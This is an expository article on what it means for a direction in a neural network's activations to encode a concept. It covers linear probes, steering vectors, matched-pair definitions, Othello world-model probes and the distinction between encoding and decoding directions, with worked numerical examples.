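# Formal definitions of what it means for a direction in activations to encode a concept

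## Activations, concepts and the split along a direction

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using long lists of numbers. A language model converts each word or piece of a word (a token) in a text into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It then updates those lists over many layers and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses or labels what the numbers in between mean.

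One popular way to supply a label is to say that the network represents a concept, such as grammatical number or the language of a text, as a direction in its intermediate activations. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally represent concepts this way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, and that a method that tests one of them may not test the others.

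### Cutting the network at one layer

A network can be split in two at a chosen layer. Everything up to that layer turns the input into a list of d numbers, the activation h. Everything after it turns h into the output, and g(h) is shorthand for that computation. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, describes each layer of a feedforward network (one where information only flows forward) as a bottleneck that fully determines what comes later. This justifies the split. If two inputs produce the same h, they produce the same output, so any use the network makes of a concept after this layer has to go through h.

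Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, need a little more care. At each token position a transformer keeps a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Both take the running total as input and add their results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

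h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and each bracket is what one layer added. In experiments on language models, h is very often this running total at one position, such as the last token of a sentence.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes explicit that attention heads take in the running totals at all preceding positions as well as the current one. The h at a single position therefore does not determine the output by itself. Writing g(h) for a transformer means either holding the activations at the other positions constant or letting h stand for the activations at all positions.

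Here, a concept C is a property of the input or output that takes definite values, such as singular or plural. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, think of a concept as something one can vary without changing anything else. For example, replacing "king" with "queen" changes the gender but not the royalty or the language. Two words or inputs that differ only in the concept form a matched pair.

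### One activation in two parts

A list of d numbers is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space. Two dimensions are enough to show the ideas in this section, so let h = (2, 1).

A direction u is a vector of length one. Take u = (0.6, 0.8), whose length is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64, which is 1. The dot product of two vectors comes from multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

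u · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

Because u has length one, this number is how far h extends along u. It is the coordinate of h along u. Going two units along u leads to the point (1.2, 1.6), and this vector is the concept component of h. Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), the remainder. The dot product of the remainder with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which is what it means for two vectors to stand at right angles, so in this split the remainder also goes by the name of orthogonal component. For any h and any direction u the recipe is the same:

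h = (u · h) u + [h − (u · h) u]

Projecting h onto u gives the first term. The two parts add up to h. Their lengths are 2 and 1, so by the Pythagorean theorem the squared length of h is 2² + 1² = 5.

Most tools in this literature are small variations on this arithmetic. A linear probe is a readout trained on labelled examples. It computes the dot product of h and a vector of learned weights, adds a constant, and predicts "plural" if the result is above zero and "singular" if it is below. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared it to a thermometer because it takes a measurement at a layer without influencing the network.

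Other tools are interventions, which change h and then run g on the result. A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to h to change the output. Adding 3u to the example gives (3.8, 3.4), which has coordinate 5 along u and the same orthogonal component. Projecting u out deletes the concept component and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Swapping replaces the coordinate along u with the one from a different input. If the other input has coordinate −1, the result is (0.2, −1.4), again with the orthogonal component unchanged.

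Nothing so far connects this split to grammatical number. The example uses the vector (0.6, 0.8) because it keeps the arithmetic simple. The direction (1, 0) would have split h into (2, 0) and (0, 1). The direction (0.8, −0.6) would have swapped the two original parts, making the old remainder the "concept component". The direction of h itself would have left no remainder. Every direction, even one drawn at random, gives an exact split of every activation, whether or not the network has been trained.

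So the existence of the split is no evidence that a network represents anything. Calling u the direction for grammatical number takes a further condition, one that ties u to the concept by way of data, or of the later layers, or both. The rival definitions agree about the arithmetic above. They differ in the condition they add. (Some of them also give up the right angle, which depends on a choice of inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles.)

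Each neuron is a direction, with a 1 in one slot and 0 everywhere else. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in language models rarely correspond to one clean property of the input. Many respond to several unrelated things, which is why the search covers all directions. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect its axes to correspond to single properties. Barez and colleagues note that no operation there singles out the individual axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the computation unchanged.

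### The last layer, where g fits on one line

At the very end of a language model g is simple enough to write out. Every token y in the vocabulary has its own vector γ(y), the unembedding vector, and the score of y is the dot product h · γ(y). A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(y | input) = exp(h · γ(y)) / Σ exp(h · γ(y′))

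where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a comparison of two words the sum cancels, and what is left is linear in h:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

For example, suppose γ("queen") = (1, 1) and γ("king") = (0.4, 0.2). Their difference is (0.6, 0.8), the u of the earlier example. With h = (2, 1), the two scores are 3 and 1, so "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "king". Deleting the concept component changes h to (0.8, −0.6). Both words now score 0.2, so they are equally likely. The coordinate along u determines the odds between these two words. The orthogonal component doesn't change those odds, but it can affect other comparisons, including whether a word for a monarch is likely at all.

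This is close to the strongest case for the idea that a direction stands for something, but the result is modest. Any two words have a difference vector, so the calculation gives only a direction that separates "queen" from "king". For that direction to represent gender, the differences between "woman" and "man", "actress" and "actor", and other such pairs would have to point the same way. That alignment is an additional fact about the network, and it could have been otherwise.

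The formula also applies only at the last layer. At earlier layers, g contains many nonlinear layers, and the terms do not cancel so neatly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) stresses this limit because other papers cite theorems about the final layer to support claims about middle layers, which those theorems do not cover.

### Where the hypothesis came from

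The idea is older than modern language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network learns for individual words, and found that some relations between words correspond to nearly constant offsets. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Adding a single gender vector to "king" therefore gives roughly the vector for "queen".

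There were early doubts about how far this generalises. The usual test is to complete "a is to b as c is to …" with the word whose vector is closest in angle to b − a + c. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one released in 2016.

The general statement dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues described networks as having features of the input "represented as directions in activation space". "Feature" is the common word in this literature for what a network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. They gave several reasons to expect such representations. Most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, with nonlinear steps in between. A neuron that matches its input against a template will give a larger output for a better match. And if an earlier layer stores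 a feature along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it with a single dot product. They added that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. These are plausibility arguments. The paper's experiments used tiny networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far the findings would carry over to real networks.

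The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on quickly. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for it and counted 2 papers from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. The total as of December 2025 was 612, including three papers from before 2022, the oldest a 1976 paper on how people picture numbers along a line. A large share of the recent papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools, and far fewer test it.

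Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, called the usual statement of the hypothesis vague and separated two versions of it. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong version all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. Later work has found counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Barez and colleagues now treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

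The problem with the weak version is that almost nothing could refute it. If someone shows that a feature has no direction, a defender can reply that the hypothesis covers only some features and that this isn't one of them. For this reason, Lee and colleagues want every claim to name its model, layer, feature and data.

Both versions are claims about how many features have a direction, but neither includes a definition of what it means for a concept to have a direction. Without that definition, we can't tell which features to count.

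### Six conditions on a direction

Park and colleagues distinguished three things people had meant by saying that a direction encodes a concept: differences between matched pairs lie along one line, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Work on feature sums, erasure and information adds three more conditions that might make u the direction for C, bringing the total to six.

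- Constant differences: changing the value of C and nothing else always moves h along u, which makes u an encoding direction.
- Linear readout: a probe whose weights point along u recovers the value of C from h, which makes u a decoding direction.
- Adding up: h is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength in the input, and u is the direction of the vector for C. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state this separately from linear readout and prove that readout demands more.
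- Removal: once u has been projected out of every activation, no linear readout can predict C better than a constant guess.
- Information: the component along u carries the information that h holds about C, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) measures by treating that component and the remainder as statistically independent.
- Swapping: giving h the coordinate along u of an input with a different value of C changes the output as if C itself had changed.

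Saved activations and the right labels are enough to check the conditions on differences, readout, sums and removal. Checking the swapping condition requires running the later layers, because it is a condition on g.

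## Definition by constant differences between matched pairs

Ten years after Mikolov and colleagues found nearly constant offsets between word vectors, Park and colleagues turned the observation into a definition. In a short talk on the work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and recalled giving up on the question of whether it was true and asking what it meant instead.

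The definition starts from text rather than the network. A concept is a hidden variable that the context influences and that influences the next word. Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values, 0 and 1, and keep track of the order, so male→female is the reverse of female→male. They also assume that the next word reveals the value, so "king" always means male. Veitch said that concepts in this sense "don't need to have an ontological status for the model".

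Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, meaning that every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English→French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because changing both would require a word that is both French and Russian.

### Matched words

At the last layer, the score of a word y is the dot product h · γ(y). A concept has a direction b among the word vectors if, for every matched pair of words y₀ and y₁,

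γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = α b, with α > 0.

Park and colleagues call b the unembedding representation of the concept. The number α can vary between pairs but must be positive. In the earlier example, γ("queen") − γ("king") was (0.6, 0.8). If γ("woman") − γ("man") is (0.3, 0.4), then b = (0.6, 0.8) fits both pairs, with α equal to 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If the second difference were (−0.3, −0.4) instead, it would lie on the same line but violate the definition, because it would point in the opposite direction from the first and make α negative.

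The measurement theorem follows in one line:

log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = h · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) = α (h · b)

The first equality holds because the softmax normalizer cancels, and the second holds by definition. So b is a decoding direction, in that a single linear readout gives the log-odds for every matched pair, up to a scale factor that depends on the pair. For example, with h = (2, 1), the log-odds are 2 for "queen" over "king" and 1 for "woman" over "man".

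A probe trained on labelled text can learn a direction other than b. If the French texts in its training data are mostly about men, a probe for language may also pick up gender. The vector b comes from the word vectors alone, so this correlation doesn't affect it, and Park and colleagues suggest one might view it as an ideal probe.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a converse in *All or None*. If the log-odds of two word pairs are proportional to each other in every context, then the two difference vectors are parallel, ignoring components that never affect the output. So at the last layer, the definition amounts to a claim about the model's predictions. This equivalence doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the differences between nonsense strings could be parallel too.

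The definition is also very strict. Park and colleagues use the test sentence "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". Here "king" should be far likelier than "queen", because the sentence has already mentioned the queen. If the differences were exactly parallel, "man" would also have to be likelier than "woman" by a proportionate margin, and nothing in the sentence justifies that. We should therefore expect a good language model to satisfy the definition only approximately.

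### Matched contexts

The vectors γ(y) belong to words, whereas the network computes h from a context, so Park and colleagues give a separate definition for contexts. Compare "He is the monarch of England," with "She is the monarch of England,", and let h₀ and h₁ be their activations at the last layer. The concept C has a direction a in activation space if h₁ − h₀ is a positive multiple of a for every two contexts that meet these conditions:

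- P(C = 1 | h₁) > P(C = 1 | h₀)
- P(Z | C, h₁) = P(Z | C, h₀) for every concept Z that is causally separable from C

In the example, moving from the "he" context to the "she" context must make a female word more likely. Among words of either gender, it must not change the odds of French versus English, or of capitals versus lower case. Park and colleagues call the direction a the embedding representation. It is an encoding direction because h moves along it when the concept changes.

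The measurement theorem translates both conditions into dot products. Write b_C and b_Z for the word directions of the two concepts. Raising the odds of C means that a · b_C > 0, and leaving the odds of Z alone means that a · b_Z = 0. Now add c times a to any activation h:

- log-odds of a pair differing in C: α (h + c a) · b_C = α (h · b_C) + α c (a · b_C), which rises with c
- log-odds of a pair differing in Z: α′ (h + c a) · b_Z = α′ (h · b_Z), which does not contain c

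This is the intervention theorem. Much of its content is already in the definition, which rules out any change to separable concepts. The theorem adds that a step observed between a few contexts has the same effect on the log-odds from any starting point and at any size.

The two directions a and b can differ. Suppose b is still (0.6, 0.8) for gender, and the direction for capitalisation, from "king" to "King", is (1, 0). Then a must be perpendicular to (1, 0) and have a positive dot product with b, which leaves only the direction a = (0, 1). Starting from h = (2, 1), adding a raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" from 2 to 2.8 and keeps those of "King" over "king" at 2. Adding b raises the first to 3 but also raises the second to 2.6, so the best vector for reading gender is unsuitable for changing gender without affecting capitalisation.

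### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the definitions on LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 language model with 4,096 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They collected matched pairs for 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard collection of word analogies and covered grammar (verb forms, plurals, comparatives) and relations such as country→capital. Four paired words with their translations, and the last paired common words with rarer synonyms. Every word had to be a single token, which ruled out "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". That left 4 to 63 pairs per concept, with only 11 for male→female.

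For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs for that concept and measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along that average. They measured this with an inner product fitted to the vocabulary instead of the ordinary dot product. They did the same with the differences between 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the matched pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

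This test is fairly easy to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, so differences that share even a modest component stand out from those of random pairs. Passing is evidence that the differences have a component in common, which is weaker than being parallel, as the definition requires. Still, the thing→part result shows that a list of related word pairs can fail.

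In a second experiment, Park and colleagues tested the directions on data they had not used to compute them. They took random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia and calculated h · b with the French→Spanish direction. The result was mostly negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, as the measurement theorem predicts. The male→female direction did not separate the two languages.

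The context definition was harder to test because prompts that differ in only one concept are difficult to find. Park and colleagues therefore calculated a from b, using the covariance of the word vectors. They then added multiples of the male→female vector to h for 15 sentence openings after which "king" was the model's top prediction. The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" stayed about the same.

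For the opening "Long live the", the top predictions were at first "king" and "King". The top prediction became "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" at 0.2. By 0.3, "king" had dropped out of the top five, which were now the two spellings of "queen" followed by "lady", "woman" and "women". The results were worse for the opening "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". The top prediction at 0.2 was "her", which doesn't fit the grammar, and at higher strengths "woman" stayed ahead of "queen".

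Results like that don't contradict the theorem, which fixes the ratios between particular words' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three people behind the original definition, makes this point about the earlier work. "King" and "king" can keep their ratio while both lose probability to an unrelated word. In one example, Gemma-3-4B reads "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Steering towards third-person verbs should move probability from "maintain" to "maintains", but when the team added a probe vector to h, a good deal of the probability went to "to" along the way.

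Their alternative recalculates the step as it goes. For a probe vector b, each small change Δh solves

Cov(γ | h) Δh = ε b

where ε is a small number and Cov(γ | h) is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns to them. The 2023 experiment had used the same kind of equation with every word in the vocabulary weighted equally. Since the probabilities shift as h moves, the new path can bend. They prove that, given an ideal probe and predictions in which the concept separates cleanly from everything else, the endpoint disturbs the other predictions as little as possible.

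This is a problem for the idea of one constant direction, because the best step now depends on the starting value of h. However, when the added vector was the average difference between contexts such as "He is the" and "She is the", plain addition often shifted little probability to unrelated words, although it could still change their ranking.

### Why training might produce constant differences

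*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of language to study why a network trained only to predict the next word would have parallel differences at all. In this model, each word is a full list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal, female and plural, and a context determines only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The task is to predict the full list from the context.

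In this setting, a concept is linearly encoded if changing it while holding all other concepts constant always moves the word vector by a positive multiple of one unit vector u. Applying the same condition to context vectors gives a unit vector v. Jiang and colleagues call the representation matched if u = v, in which case reading and steering would use the same direction.

One of their two explanations applies when a concept is independent of the others. In any given context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of female over male are then the same whether or not the word is royal or plural. Those log-odds are the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the female and male word vectors. If the differences for all pairs have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, their projections onto the space the context vectors span must be equal, and therefore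 parallel. But real concepts are rarely independent, and the argument doesn't cover contexts that settle the gender.

The other explanation covers exactly those contexts. After a context that settles the gender as female, every male word should have probability zero, which softmax can only approach. Training can therefore always reduce the error a little by making the differences longer. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem, with one context vector f₁ for "female" and one f₀ for "male", and a loss that adds up

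exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

over all the differences Δ between matched words. Each Δ faces the same two context vectors. As it grows, its random starting value matters less and less, and the direction it settles into depends only on f₁ and f₀. They prove that under gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network in small steps, the cosine between any two of the differences approaches 1. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) If training adjusts the context vectors too, from a suitable start, f₁ − f₀ ends up pointing the same way as well.

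The proof covers a small part of the training problem, but simulations of the whole simplified model gave results close to the proof's. With three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the average cosine was between 0.97 and 1.00 for pairs of word differences for the same concept, and between 0.97 and 0.99 for word differences paired with context differences.

LLaMA-2 fits the pattern more loosely. Jiang and colleagues gave it the same sentences in two languages and compared the average difference in h with the word directions. The French–Spanish difference aligned best with word directions for related changes of language, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. They attribute the gap to the complexity of natural language, and add that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. I read the theory as showing that next-word prediction pushes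 models towards constant differences, but not how close a real model comes to having them.

### Earlier layers

The main objection to this definition is that both theorems hold only at the last layer, the same limit noted for the softmax formula. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address intermediate layers, where most people look for concepts and add steering vectors.

Lee and colleagues note that the theory predicts linear structure at the last layer, but experiments usually find it most clearly in the middle layers. For sentiment, both probing and steering work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. The clearest nonlinear representations in their survey come mostly from the last layer. They consider the reason for this mismatch an open problem.

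Some concepts are hard to capture with matched pairs of words. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, which has no obvious opposite to pair it with. Later work on hierarchical concepts relaxes the need for pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that "The earth is flat" is untrue even though no single word in it is untrue. Even good pairs can be ambiguous. Going from "king" to "queen" changes the gender, but it also changes the first letter from k to q and moves one rank down in a deck of cards.

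Their reply is to drop the word vectors and work with activations from any layer. A concept becomes a unit vector μ in an idealised space, and a map Ψ connects that space to the activations. To find μ, they run the network on contrasting prompts, take the difference in h for each pair, apply Ψ and rescale the result to length one. They treat the rescaled differences x as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

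density of x ∝ exp(κ μ · x)

The larger κ is, the more tightly the differences cluster around μ. This condition is weaker than requiring all differences to be parallel, since they only need to scatter around a common direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate of μ is the sum of the rescaled differences, scaled to length one.

If Ψ leaves the activations unchanged, this method is the same as the common one of averaging the differences in activations between two sets of prompts, except that each difference counts equally regardless of its length. The two methods gave very similar directions in the paper's experiments, which offers a statistical rationale for the common method.

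But the framework doesn't extend the theorems to earlier layers. Its definition leaves out the later layers g, so it doesn't link μ to the output. Finding μ also isn't evidence that the concept has a direction, because any collection of differences has a best-fitting μ unless they cancel exactly. The value of κ would show whether the differences cluster. Nguyen and Leng do support their directions with experiments, including more accurate monitoring of truthfulness than a rival method achieved on three LLaMA-2 models. However, their version of the king-and-queen steering test again changes h at the last layer.

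### Three kinds of linearity in vision models

Images are a hard case for constant differences, because the same concept can look completely different from one kind of picture to another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether the step from two to three is the same for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They first separate three properties that people often run together:

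- Separability: a linear readout can tell the values of the concept apart.
- Directional linearity: the differences between matched pairs are all multiples of one vector.
- Additivity: the differences are all the same vector, including its length.

A direction can separate two values of a concept perfectly even when the differences between matched pairs are not constant. Suppose two images of a 2 have activations (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the matching images of a 3 have activations (1, 3) and (1, 1). The first coordinate separates the 2s from the 3s perfectly, but the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which point in nearly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.8). If the second 3 were at (2, 10) instead, the differences would be (1, 3) and (2, 6). These are parallel but not equal, so they satisfy directional linearity without additivity. Park and colleagues use the directional definition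 and also require each difference to be a positive multiple of the same vector.

Sonthalia and colleagues studied 46 vision models and 10 concepts, including number, age, and changes such as clean to dirty. They could not use exact matched pairs because a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, for example, also differ in style and stroke. Instead, they paired images to minimize the total distance between partners' activations. This assumes that images with nearby activations are alike in everything except the concept. They then measured the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference of the other pairs, and compared it with the cosine for random pairs.

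When the direction and the differences came from the same kind of image, the direction beat the random baseline in 99.1% of tests. When they came from different kinds, it did so in only 52.2%. For two→three, the figures were 100% and 46.9%. One model trained on labelled images had a detectable two→three direction for each kind of image, but in 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds, the direction did no better than chance. The paper calls this fragmented linearity, meaning that the model has a separate direction for the concept for each kind of image.

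In a CLIP model, which learned from images paired with text, all 12 comparisons beat chance. The cosines for two→three were between 0.51 and 0.74 within a kind of image, but only between 0.08 and 0.29 across kinds. Even a cosine of 0.29 means an angle of about 73 degrees, so the differences across kinds have a statistically detectable component in common but are far from sharing one direction.

How well a direction carried over also depended on the concept. Comparisons across kinds of image beat the baseline 99.3% of the time for dog→horse and 94.6% for young→old, but 18.3% for dry→wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest this is because a horse keeps its shape in a photo and a sketch, while three fingers and a written 3 share no such visual cue. For all ten concepts, those of the 46 models with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have more consistent directions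 across kinds. In these models, a direction learned from one kind of image also worked better as a probe on another.

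## Definition by what a linear probe can read

In the example with two images of a 2 and two of a 3, one coordinate separated the digits perfectly even though the differences between matched pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions. The second definition treats that separation as enough. A layer encodes a concept C if some linear function of h predicts C within a stated error on a stated distribution of inputs. For a concept with two values, this means that there are weights b and a constant c for which

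P(the sign of b · h + c gives the wrong value of C) ≤ ε

when the inputs come from that distribution. The vector b is the decoding direction. For a concept with more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per value and picks the value with the highest score.

The error ε has to be well below that of a constant guess. If 90% of the subjects in a dataset are singular, answering "singular" every time is wrong only 10% of the time. The probe also has to work on examples it was not fitted to. In d dimensions, a linear function can fit any labels on d + 1 examples, barring coincidences such as three points on one line. A LLaMA-2 7B activation has 4,096 numbers, so a probe could perfectly fit 4,097 labels chosen by coin flips.

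Without the restriction to linear functions, the definition would rule out almost nothing. As long as h still determines the input text, a sufficiently powerful function could work out any property of the text from h, whether or not the network had computed it. The best argument for choosing linear functions is that a single neuron in the next layer can compute the same dot product as the probe, apart from any rescaling between the layers, and other neurons in that layer could do the same for other concepts. This shows that later layers could use the probe's reading, but not that they do.

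### Black and white, mine and yours

The result of a probing experiment can depend on how researchers name the concept. A well-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained a small transformer on sequences of legal moves. The model learned to predict legal next moves without being given the rules or told that there was a board.

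Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of every tile (black, white or empty) from the activations. Small nonlinear probes did this well, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they used "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player. Black discs therefore count as "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns. These were the accuracies at the best layer for each probe:

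| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the tile at that turn | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains the gap. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose that h contains m and t along two directions. For any linear function f of m and t, f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) = f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1). To detect black discs, f would have to be positive at the first two points and negative at the other two, which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

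The 75% is also close to what a probe that can't read colour would score. Slightly over half the tiles are occupied on average over a full game, so a probe that always identified empty tiles and picked one of the two colours at random for the others would score about 73%.

So the same activations satisfy the definition for "mine" and fail it for "black", even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They give the example of a hypothetical network that calculates gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance.

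Two studies can also use the same name for different concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" in one paper means the change from "king" to "queen", and in another it means gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". A successful probe for one of these concepts is not evidence about the other.

The Othello finding has held up. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies at each layer for "mine" and "yours", and reports that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the network.

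Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the network's predicted moves. To change a tile from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's vector for "mine" to h at each layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the added vector.

But the board doesn't explain every prediction. From about move 30 on, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read all 64 tiles. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may suffice late in the game, when most of the empty tiles are legal moves.

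### Two directions from the same data

Steering with the probe's own weights worked in Othello, but a good direction for reading a concept can be quite different from the direction in which the concept moves h. Given activations with labels, there are two common ways to calculate a direction. One is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other:

m = μ₁ − μ₀

The other is to fit a readout by regression, which gives

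b = Σ⁻¹ m

up to length, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, this b (with the right threshold) makes fewer errors than any other readout, linear or not.

Suppose h has two coordinates. The first averages 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, while the second averages 0 for both, so m = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then

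Σ⁻¹ m = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

so the probe points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. It gives a large weight to a coordinate that carries no information about number on its own.

That weight is useful because the coordinates share most of their noise, so subtracting 0.8 times the second removes much of the noise from the first. The gap between the class averages is 1 with or without the subtraction, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. With equally common classes and a threshold halfway between their averages, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

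### Signal and distractor

Neuroimaging researchers had met this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues imagine one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first. This gives both sensors weights of equal magnitude, although the signal reaches only one of them. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

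Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, brought the same model to neural networks. They write each activation as

h = s a + t v

Here s is the signal, such as grammatical number, and it moves h along the direction a. The distractor t is anything else that varies, and it moves h along v. In a language model, t could be another concept, such as the topic of the text.

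An exact readout of s must satisfy two equations:

b · a = 1 and b · v = 0

With a = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), the solution is b = (1, −1), because (1, −1) · h = s for every value of t. If v changes to (1, 2), b must change to (1, −0.5), even though the concept still moves h along a. In two dimensions, the distractor v alone determines the line on which b lies, and a affects only b's length and sign.

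The example with correlation 0.8 is a noisier version of this. Most of its noise lies along (1, 1), so the probe turns towards (1, −1). The rest of the noise keeps the probe from turning all the way.

This is the difference between an encoding direction and a decoding direction. Haufe and colleagues call a the activation pattern and b the extraction filter. They prove that each readout has exactly one matching pattern, provided that whatever the pattern leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the readout's output:

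a = Cov(h, b · h) / Var(b · h) = Σ b / (b · Σ b)

For the probe (1, −0.8), Σ b is (0.36, 0) and b · Σ b is 0.36, so a = (1, 0), which recovers the difference of means. The covariance of all the activations, without separating the classes, gives the same answer here. The directions a and b are the same when Σ b is a multiple of b. This is true for every b if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is rare in practice.

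But the formula can't correct a poor readout. It returns a pattern for any b, even a random one, and that pattern reflects whatever varies with the readout's output.

Experiments on vision networks show that the two directions can be far apart. For each neuron in the image classifier VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues estimated the part of the input that carried the neuron's output, subtracted it, and measured how much of the output a linear readout could still recover. When they used the neuron's weights as the signal direction, the subtraction in the higher layers removed little more of the recoverable output than it did with a random direction. Using the covariance formula removed much more, though a considerable amount remained in the last few layers.

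Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared both directions with measured changes in h. They added timestamps to medical images, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the body parts of computer-generated birds, then recorded how the activations differed between each original image and its altered version. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and for all three kinds of change, the covariance formula applied to the true labels came closer to the actual change in h than a classifier's weights did. (With two classes, this version of the formula is exactly the difference of means.) As expected, the classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

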